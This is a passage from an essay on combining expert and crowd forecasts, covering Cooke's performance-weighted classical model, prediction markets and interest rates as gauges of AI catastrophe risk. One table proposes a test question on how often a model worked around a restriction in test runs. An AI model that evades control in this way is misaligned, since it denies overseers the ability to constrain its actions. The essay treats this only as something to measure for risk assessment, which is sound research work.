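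The evidence for extremizing is weaker on Metaculus than in the tournament. In Sevilla's analysis, extremizing the average log odds away from 50% reduced the Brier score by only about 4%. The Metaculus Prediction's success on the 1,033 questions is consistent with this but isn't independent confirmation, because that pool both changed the weights and extremized, and the two sets of questions probably overlap.

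### From months to decades

These data show how to pool forecasts when there are hundreds of questions that resolve within months. An organiser can then measure skill, fit an extremizing factor and correct both as new results arrive. In Powell and colleagues' study, about 20% of the events happened, so the data also provide little evidence about how to pool forecasts of events with a probability of 1% or less.

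Extremizing may be riskier for distant events. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that, even among forecasts made in the last 60 days before resolution, their recalibration step could add noise to the earlier ones. They suspect overfitting. They also argue that people are often about equally ignorant of the far future, so their disagreements reflect less separate evidence. For long-range questions, they suggest giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their answers on the probit scale.

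Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. For discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, the correlation was 0.44. Between questions inside and outside an expert's specialty, the correlations were 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. A good short-term record in geopolitics therefore deserves some weight on a long-term question about AI, but less than on a question about next month's election.

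## Expert panels: weights from test questions with known answers

Risk assessors often need probabilities from specialists who have never made a scored forecast. During the eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995, officials needed volcanologists' estimates of the danger and couldn't wait for hundreds of questions to resolve. Nuclear regulators needed similar estimates for reactor accidents, and the World Health Organization needed them for contaminated food. All of them used the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It weights specialists by their results on a short test in their own field.

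Panels need the test because experts often judge their own uncertainty poorly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

### Cooke's classical model, step by step

Most test questions require experts to estimate a quantity. For example, a US panel on foodborne illness was told that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and had to estimate how many were positive. The answer was 200.

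Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the method:

1. For each quantity, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
2. The analyst scores each expert's calibration by counting how often the truth fell into each of the four intervals that these figures create.
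3. The analyst scores each expert's information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
4. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get zero weight. The others get weights in proportion to calibration × information.
5. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, which makes it a linear pool.

For calibration, let nᵢ be the number of true answers in interval i and eᵢ the number expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. With ten questions, the expected numbers are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The analyst calculates

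G = 2 × Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ / eᵢ)

where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large, which comes from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

To score information, the analyst sets a scale for each question that covers all the experts' figures and the true answer, with a 10% margin at each end. If interval i has probability pᵢ and takes up a share rᵢ of the scale, the information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions.

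Suppose the panel's scale runs from 0 to 100 on every question. Expert A always answers 30, 50 and 70, which gives an information score of 0.55. Expert B always answers 40, 50 and 60, which gives a score of 1.15. Everyone else falls below the cutoff.

| Expert | Truth below low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high figure | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
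| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 76% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 24% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, but four in ten missed the true value, when only about one in ten should have. If A gives a 5% chance that the sea will rise by more than two metres and B gives 20%, the pooled forecast is 8.5%, compared with 12.5% under equal weights.

A single question can change this a lot. The next table shows what happens if one true answer falls on the other side of one of B's limits.

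| B's misses out of ten | B's calibration | B's weight | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 49% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 24% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.014 | 4% | 5.6% |

The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the same test questions. This often removes most of the panel. In 12 of the 33 applications, one expert got all the weight. Cooke says zero weight isn't a rejection, because the remaining experts already capture what the others would add. That argument is harder to accept when a panel has two camps, since a single expert can represent only one of them.

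### Gains outside the test questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined the 33 applications, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. Its combined score (calibration × information) was typically 3.4 times as high.

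The quantities that expert panels are asked to estimate rarely become known, so researchers score the pooled estimates on the test questions instead. Scoring the pool on the same questions that set its weights would not be a fair test, so they set the weights on some of the test questions and score the pool on the rest.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights, by removing one question at a time in 14 panels. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the panels. If the two schemes were equally good, performance weights would win in nine or more panels about a fifth of the time by luck.

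Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a single question tilts the weights toward experts who did badly on it. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads. If half the tosses land heads, the experts deserve equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the pooled chance of heads rises to 68% and the pool does badly at predicting the missing tail. The objection is sound, but it also confirms that one question can change the weights a lot.

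In 13 panels with long tests, Cooke instead split the questions in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (*The effect of the number of seed variables*, 2014) tried every possible split in 62 panels. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020) extended that test to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 test questions.

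| Analysis | Panels | Comparisons won by performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | 13 | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 of 49 |

These five results are not independent, because the 49 panels include the 33, the earlier analyses drew on the same database, and Cooke or a later co-author took part in every analysis except Clemen's. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores don't match those from the standard software.

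Performance weights probably raise the combined score on new questions, but by much less than on the questions used to set the weights. In the 33 panels, the score with performance weights was typically 3.4 times the score with equal weights on the questions used to set them, and 1.4 times on new questions. In the 49 panels, it was typically 1.6 times on new questions.

All of that gain came from narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss in calibration for a large gain in information, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the ranges. That may be a good trade for an engineer choosing between designs, but someone who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a catastrophe has more reason to keep the wider ranges.

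Evidence on the accuracy of single estimates is more mixed. Cooke mentions an early study that found no significant difference in how close the two pools' medians came to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues later found the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions, but these all came from re-splitting the same 62 panels.

Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 middle figures was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score them. Most of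 the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the full distributions, which requires no test questions.

### What ten questions can reveal

Ten questions are too few to rank good yes-or-no forecasters, as the tournament data showed. Defenders of the classical model reply that its calibration scores differ enormously between experts. In the 33 panels, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. A short test can detect someone whose 90% ranges usually miss the true answer, even if it can't separate two careful experts.

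Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members, question by question, and repeated this 1,000 times. If no expert were consistently better, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

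Some experts are better than others at giving ranges, but their weights can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concede that such tests validate the method but not any specific set of weights.

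More test questions would help, but they take time to write and answer. Colson and Cooke found that the weights became much more stable as the share of questions used to set them rose to about 70%. But they found no link between the number of test questions in a study and the advantage of performance weights on new questions, which depended more on the quality of the best expert.

The method also rewards calibration over the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cooke compares two imaginary forecasters, each making 1,000 rain forecasts spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168. Cooke treats this as a flaw in the Brier score and similar scores, because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong.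 But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster, and a pooler with enough past data could correct the probabilities.

Clemen also asked whether the weights reward honest answers on each question. Cooke guarantees only that honesty maximizes an expert's expected score in the long run, over many questions. With ten questions, an expert who cares about influence could still gain by moving some answers away from what they believe.

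### Discussion before pooling: the IDEA protocol

The classical model can limit contact between experts to training and a briefing, whereas the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has them discuss the question. Each expert first investigates it and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss the evidence with a facilitator's help, and privately submit a second estimate, without having to agree. An analyst then combines the answers, but the protocol doesn't specify how to weight them.

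Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, tested performance weights in IARPA's geopolitical tournament, with 150 participants and 155 questions over four years. From the third year, they put the previous year's best performers into groups of their own without telling them. In 2013–14, one of these groups had the best average Brier score, though its lead was not statistically significant.

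Applying Cooke's weights within that group improved its score slightly. This gain was not significant either, and the researchers calculated the weights from the same questions they used to score the pool. Selecting good forecasters had already made the group's members more alike in skill, so weighting them differently could improve the score less.

Most participants who changed their minds after the discussion moved toward the correct answer, and more active participants had better scores. No control group made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Participants with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated, which is a reason not to reward narrow ranges on their own.

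Panels on AI risk usually ask for probabilities of events, but almost all the evidence for Cooke's weights comes from questions about quantities. In their later paper on pooling predictions, Hanea and colleagues warn that scoring event probabilities reliably takes many more test questions. They therefore tried substitutes for test scores, such as the quality of people's reasoning, their prior knowledge and their willingness to change their minds. Most of these schemes beat the simple average and the median on three data sets, but most performed about as well as each other.

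### Test questions for AI catastrophe

Cooke and colleagues suggest starting with an experiment that would answer the target question, even if nobody could run it, then looking for similar measurements that already exist but are unpublished. For AI catastrophe, that experiment would be to deploy very advanced AI in many copies of the world and count the disasters. This is impossible, but it is more practical to measure things related to parts of the experiment. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, for instance, breaks a risk into how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed and how much harm follows.

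The table lists possible test questions. Each asks for a range, and organisers could keep the answers secret until the experts had finished.

| Part of the risk | Possible test question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems evading control | In what share of 500 unpublished test runs did a model work around a restriction? | Models may behave differently in staged tests |
| AI helping attackers | How many hours will a new model need to break into a simulated company network? | Real defenders respond to attacks |
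| Slow human response | How many days did developers take to detect their last 20 serious incidents? | People may react faster to a larger threat |
| Size of the harm | How much money will cybercrime cost next year? | Sources disagree about the losses |

Many test questions about AI risk could be unusable because the panel may not agree on the answer. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop of 22 experts that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to check a risk model against past events. The workshop also found that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm, so a single test may be unfair to half the panel.

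The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes forecasts of smaller AI harms, cybercrime losses and much larger harms. Once the smaller questions resolve, an analyst could use them to weight the same people's forecasts of catastrophe. But yes-or-no questions about rare harms provide little information. If events that an expert puts at 1% really happen 5% of the time, there is still a 60% chance that none of ten such events will happen, in which case the expert's record won't reveal the error.

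A test built from ranges checks experts' 5%, 50% and 95% figures, but much of the dispute over AI catastrophe concerns probabilities below 5%. A skeptic and a worried expert could also give identical ranges for next year's cybercrime losses, because they disagree mainly about what much more capable systems would do. The test would need questions on which the two camps expect different answers. A pilot survey could find them by asking both camps for ranges and dropping any question on which the ranges largely overlap.

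No AI risk elicitation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighted its human experts by their answers to test questions. In the closest work, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play experts with different backgrounds. The models estimated cybersecurity risks and revised their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Because the risks themselves usually can't be observed, Lorenz and Fritz checked the method on related quantities with verifiable values. These checks assess the method as a whole, whereas Cooke's weights depend on comparing individual experts.

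The work involved may partly explain the gap. Cooke and colleagues prefer interviews or supervised meetings to mailed questionnaires, and say that finding good test questions requires close knowledge of the subject. In the 2018 ice sheet study, agreeing on the best questions took longer than writing them. An AI panel could try a simpler version by adding ten test questions to an existing survey and publishing the pooled forecast with and without the weights. I would use the test results to remove experts whose ranges miss most of the answers, and give the rest nearly equal weights.

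## Markets and polls compared: money at stake as a weight

A prediction market weights traders by how much money they have and how much of it they will risk. This avoids the work of weighting people by test questions, where an organiser has to write the questions, score the answers and choose a formula.

### How a market turns money into weights

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out the weights for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose the price is m and a trader believes the probability is p. If p is above m, the trader stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on "yes". If p is below m, they stake (m − p)/m on "no". Bets on the two sides match when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders'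 probabilities, so such a market is a linear pool.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes more than $1 billion of damage next year. Trader A has $100 and believes the probability is 20%. Trader B has $300 and believes it is 4%. The price settles at (100 × 20% + 300 × 4%) / 400 = 8%. A spends $13 on "yes" contracts at 8 cents each, and B spends $150 on "no" contracts at 92 cents each, so each trader buys 163 contracts. The table shows their money before and after, and the price of a similar contract a year later if neither changes their mind.

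| | A's money | B's money | Price of a similar contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $300 | 8.0% |
| After, if the event does not happen | $87 | $313 | 7.5% |
| After, if the event happens | $250 | $150 | 14.0% |

If you treat each trader's share of the money as the probability that their forecasts are the right ones, the shares change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. When an event happens that A thought five times as likely as B did, A's share rises from 25% to 62.5%. Years without an event shift the money slowly, and after ten similar contracts on which nothing happens, the price is still 4.8%.

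Past winnings therefore act as performance weights. Over any sequence of events, the market's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. This limit is 1.39 for A, however many questions follow, but 13.8 for a trader who starts with a millionth of the money, so a market may take a long time to give much weight to a skilled forecaster who starts with little.

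A trader's weight also depends on confidence. Cautious traders often stake a fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this has the same effect as averaging their own beliefs with the market price. The weight is then wealth times that fraction. If B stakes half the Kelly amount, the opening price rises from 8% to 10.4%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Prices can differ much more from the average belief when traders follow other rules. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of the US exchange Kalshi, describes a result by the economist Charles Manski for equally rich traders who bet all their money on the side they prefer. At a price of 5 cents, 5% of them must be backing "yes". If those backers think the probability is barely above 5% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average belief is 0.25%. If the backers are certain and everyone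 else is just below 5%, the average is 9.75%. Experimenters have also tested the link between prices and average beliefs in the laboratory. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, stress that this link depends on restrictive assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk and how they use information.

### Markets against polls in the same tournament

The best evidence on whether a market weights forecasts better than a statistician does comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a prediction poll, alone or in a team. It ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores. According to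 Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, each season lasted ten months, teams had up to 15 members, and the comparison left out superforecasters.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past performance, then recalibrated the result, as the project's usual pooling algorithm did. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions.

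The winning forecasters had both teammates and a better pooling formula, while the traders had neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi add in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that the organisers put a lot of effort into motivating the teams, while the market offered no financial incentives. The experiment therefore shows that a market's weights beat equal weights even without money, but are not the best available. It doesn't test what real money would add.

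Atanasov also reports that traders often misjudge when to bet a lot and when to bet a little. If so, stake size has some of the same weakness as self-rated expertise.

### Asking traders what they believe

A later experiment compared markets and polls using the same people. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had 535 traders state a probability each time they placed an order. The data cover 113 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. Traders who took part in at least 25 events received a $250 gift card regardless of their results, so they were competing only for a place on the leaderboard and an invitation to become superforecasters.

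The researchers fixed the pooling formula in advance, using an earlier season. The table converts their Brier scores to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.125 |
| Same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| Same, extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the pooled beliefs | 0.105 |

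The full formula scored 7.5% better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the formula's forecast with the market price gave the same score but beat the price more consistently, on 85% of questions, and that improvement was significant. Traders evidently had information that was not fully reflected in their trades.

Performance weights helped much more here than in the project's other analyses, where they added little to a recalibrated average. This may be because the weights differed so much between forecasters. Dana and colleagues gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. This is close to averaging only a select group.

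The market also weighted traders very unequally. Ten of the 535 traders ordered 44% of the shares, and fifty ordered 70%. Earnings were a reasonable guide to skill, with a correlation of 0.55 between people's earnings and the accuracy of their stated beliefs.

In the first half of a question's life, the pooled beliefs did better than the price, scoring 0.116 against 0.136 (lower is better). In the second half, the price was slightly ahead, at 0.093 against 0.096. The researchers' regression implies that when buyers and sellers quote the same price, the market is better only in the last three months before a question resolves. If their quotes were 10 percentage points apart, that period would shrink to about seven weeks.

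The design favours the stated beliefs because traders saw the current price before they answered. Their pooled answers could therefore draw on the market's information, which a separate poll could not have done. The result supports asking traders for probabilities as well as letting them trade more strongly than it supports closing the market.

### Elite crowds

In 2024 Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock published a follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which covered about 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years. Robin Hanson summarises it in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. One of the study's markets used the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson invented. Under this rule an automated trader always quotes a price, so people can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side. This market was more accurate than an ordinary exchange,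 mainly when there were few traders, and about as accurate as the elaborately pooled polls.

Who took part mattered much more. Keeping only the 2% of participants who had been most accurate in one year improved accuracy in later years by about 14–18%. It made no difference whether a market or a poll had identified them. Play-money earnings therefore seem to be as good a track record as Brier scores, at least when everyone starts with the same amount.

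On Metaculus, by contrast, small groups of top forecasters did not clearly beat the whole community, but the site had only a rough reputation score for choosing them. Part of the elite forecasters' lead in the project may come from having good teammates.

Hanson accepts the result but recommends the method only for a private owner with many questions. In a public institution, someone would have to certify the elite, and Hanson expects whoever does so to face pressure to favour insiders. This worry applies to AI risk, where each camp already thinks the other's experts are badly chosen. An open market needs no certifier, but it gives the rich more influence from the start.

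### Real money and play money

Real money could improve a market by making people work harder to find information, or damage it by giving influence to people who became rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared a real-money market with a play-money market on 208 American football games. TradeSports took real bets, averaging $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave each new member a little play money and auctioned a few prizes to the richest players.

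TradeSports' favourite won 65.9% of games, and NewsFutures' favourite won 66.8%. The markets' errors imply Brier scores of 0.219 and 0.218 respectively, against 0.227 for the average of the entrants' forecasts in a contest on the same games. The researchers suggest that the two effects of money cancelled out. Players on NewsFutures could become rich only by being right many times, and some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

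Football is a poor test for a difference, though. Information about the teams is widely available, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so even the better methods had little room to stand out. In *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events outside sport, which are closer to the questions that matter for AI.

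Strijbis and colleagues ran a real-money market on geopolitics in 2023 and 2024. Each participant received €10 to trade with, and the best trader in each round earned between €116 and €198. For about 25 of the events, they found similar questions on two polling platforms. On those events, the market had a Brier score of 0.046 and the polls had 0.073.

About nine-tenths of the market's advantage comes from the published forecasts for six contracts on one election, Argentina's 2023 presidential race. The market did worse than the poll on several unlikely disasters. In January 2023 it gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear device in Ukraine by the end of July, while the poll gave 10% for a period two months longer. Across all 55 events in the study, the market overestimated how often they would happen by around 10 percentage points.

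### Kalshi and Polymarket

Far larger markets now exist. Their main known fault is the favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and contracts on likely ones too little. Bürgi and colleagues examined more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Prices were informative and became more accurate as markets neared closing, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The bias may be shrinking.

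Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, a rival exchange. The size and even the direction of the bias there depend on how they grouped the contracts. A presidential election is one event with a separate contract for each candidate, so an average over contracts counts it many times. The last column of the table shows how often an event priced at 5 cents would happen if its contract earned the average return in the middle column, ignoring fees.

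| Exchange and grouping | Average return below 10 cents | Implied frequency at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | worse than −60% | under 2% |
| Polymarket, every dollar equal | −19.3% | 4.0% |
| Polymarket, every contract equal | −6.3% | 4.7% |
| Polymarket, every event equal | +4.1% | 5.2% |

The third of these Polymarket figures shows that the bias does not affect all events, and the first has a confidence interval that includes zero. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the usual bias in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sport. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that a single calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide differences between subjects and time horizons. There is therefore no standard correction to apply to an AI contract.

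Roberto Gomez-Cram, a finance researcher, reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts earn profits persistently and are responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. The majority of accounts supply most of the trading volume and lose money to this small group. In separate work, markets correctly predicted 78% of company earnings outcomes a day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

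Total winnings don't identify the skilled minority very well. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts in that study showed real skill. The others presumably include people who got lucky on a few enormous bets. Their winnings let them place larger bets, so lucky traders gain influence too.

Skilled forecasters with no money at stake can compete with a market. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, the company Good Judgment compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters averaged 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 on a three-outcome Brier score, where lower is better. A Bloomberg columnist calculated that betting with the superforecasters whenever they disagreed with Polymarket would have earned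 7.5% (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). But many of the daily forecasts concern the same few meetings, and Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' forecasts.

### Why money works badly for catastrophe

A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100 is worth nothing, even to someone who thinks extinction is certain, because no buyer could collect. A worried expert might therefore bid zero, so the bid doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A smaller catastrophe might leave survivors but no working exchange or currency to pay them.

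Long delays distort the other side of the market. Suppose a skeptic is certain that an event won't happen, can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and trades on an exchange that pays no interest on deposits. If "yes" costs 10 cents and the payout is five years away, "no" costs 90 cents and returns only about 2% a year, so the skeptic invests elsewhere. The table gives the highest "yes" price at which this skeptic would not buy "no".

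| Years until payout | Highest "yes" price left uncorrected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents |
| 5 | 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 32.4 cents |
| 74 (2026 to 2100) | 94.5 cents |

The skeptic would therefore want at least 94.5 cents to take the other side of the extinction contract, while the worried expert would offer nothing, so they can't trade at any price. Any trades must come from people with another motive, such as hoping to resell when the public becomes more alarmed.

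Real markets show a milder form of this problem. The Kalshi study and Dana and colleagues both cite Page and Clemen's (2013) finding that markets overprice longshots when contracts resolve far in the future, because traders don't want to lock up money in expensive bets on the likely outcome. An exchange can reduce this distortion by paying interest on deposits, but interest doesn't help traders who would be dead if they won their bets.

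Market prices are also poorly suited to very low probabilities. The lowest price on Kalshi is 1 cent, or a probability of about 1%, which is eight times the 0.12% that the skeptics gave for existential catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. Trading is also thin. Half of the Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues examined attracted less than about $9,000, even after they had excluded the smallest, so a few people could account for most of the weight.

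Hanson's automated trader always quotes a price, but it doesn't make correcting an overpriced longshot attractive. A trader who moves the price down from m to n risks losing b × ln(m/n) to win b × ln((1 − n)/(1 − m)), where the organiser sets b to control the size of the subsidy. If b is $1,000, a skeptic who pushes the price from 5% to 0.5% risks $2,303 to win $46. Even if the skeptic is right, the return is about 2% over the whole life of the contract.

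### Paying the pessimist first

Reversing the order of payment can avoid the payout problem. The skeptic pays the worried person now, and the worried person repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. Someone who expects a catastrophe can spend the money before it happens.

Suppose the skeptic pays the worried person $100 today and is repaid $160 in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. If the worried person would need a return of 4% a year to put off spending, leaving AI aside, $100 now is worth as much to them as $148 in ten years. They should accept the bet only if they think the chance of having to repay is below 148/160, or 92.5%, which puts the probability of catastrophe above 7.5%. But that threshold depends on their discount rate, which nobody else can observe.

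| Return needed to put off spending | Probability of catastrophe above which the bet is attractive |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 16% |
| 4% a year | 7.5% |
| 5% a year | Any, even zero |

For the skeptic, the bet is a loan at 4.8% a year, and the main risk is that the worried person won't repay. A 5% chance of default affects the terms as much as a 5% chance of catastrophe. Collateral would solve this, but the worried person can't spend money held in escrow before the catastrophe. The worried person also gains nothing by saving the $100, and has no reason to bet if a bank will lend at a lower rate.

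Such a bet can show that both people are sincere, but it can't produce a pooled forecast, because if one person believes the probability is 0.12% and the other believes it is 20%, both will accept odds based on almost any probability in between.

### Interest rates as evidence

Long-term interest rates offer a much larger market. If investors expected AI to end the world soon, they would have less reason to save. If they expected AI to make everyone rich, they would also save less, since money would matter less to them later. In both cases rates should rise. A standard economic formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

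r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected consumption growth, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction.

The bond market has an advantage over a catastrophe contract. Someone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and collect as soon as other investors agree, while there is still time to spend the money. The bet fails only if other investors never agree or agree too late.

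Extinction risk spread over many decades may change interest rates too little to detect. A 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, adds 0.30 percentage points to the interest rate, while the skeptics' 0.12% adds 0.0016 points. Even if every investor switched from one estimate to the other, rates would move by less than a third of a point, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing could easily hide that change. If the 20% risk fell within the next ten years, it would add 2.2 points, which would be much easier to see.

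Expected growth has a far stronger effect. With γ equal to 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 8 percentage points to interest rates. High rates could mean that investors expect a boom, a disaster or some of each, and a boom and a disaster would require opposite policies. Low rates are decent evidence that the people who own most of the money don't expect upheaval soon. But they are almost no evidence about a moderate risk later in the century, and they weight opinions by wealth, including those of many investors who have never thought about the question.

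### Markets on warning events

Contracts on smaller, nearer-term events, such as the billion-dollar accident in the first example, avoid most of these problems. They resolve soon, the winner can spend the money, and an exchange can run many of them. Their weakness is that forecasting a catastrophe from them requires a further judgment about how likely the warning event is to lead to one. In this example, a skeptic and a worried expert agree completely about the warning event but can still disagree about the catastrophe.

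| | Skeptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the warning event | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.02% | 15.6% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |

At a price of 10 cents, neither would trade. If the event happened, the skeptic would move to 1% and the worried expert to 60%, and no money would change hands. They disagree only about the second and third rows, which the market doesn't price.

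A warning market is informative about the two camps only if they expect different results, as A and B did with their 20% and 4%. The outcome then shifts money, and therefore influence, toward whoever understood the danger better. Using the new weights to pool their views on catastrophe still assumes that skill at predicting accidents carries over to predicting catastrophe. Test questions require the same assumption, but traders choose their own questions and can avoid those they would do badly on.

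### Interests in the outcome

Shares in an AI company are a different kind of stake from a bet, though people sometimes describe employees of these companies as having "skin in the game". Shares pay if the company prospers, whatever their owner predicted, so unlike a bet they don't directly reward an accurate estimate of risk, and they may reward a biased one.

Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million, and publicly giving a high estimate of catastrophe would raise the chance of a law that halves their value by one percentage point. The employee's expected loss from speaking up is $10,000. A survey that offers little or no prize for accuracy can't offset that loss. Anonymity removes most of the incentive to understate the risk, though it doesn't stop people from coming to believe what suits them.

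The bias could run in either direction. Shareholders may want to play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play up how powerful the technology will be to attract investors. Someone whose salary comes from grants to reduce AI risk has an interest in playing up the danger. Sellers of forecasts have interests too. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that Mellers and Tetlock, who wrote the paper on elite crowds with Atanasov and Witkowski, had founded Good Judgment, which sells the services of such a crowd.

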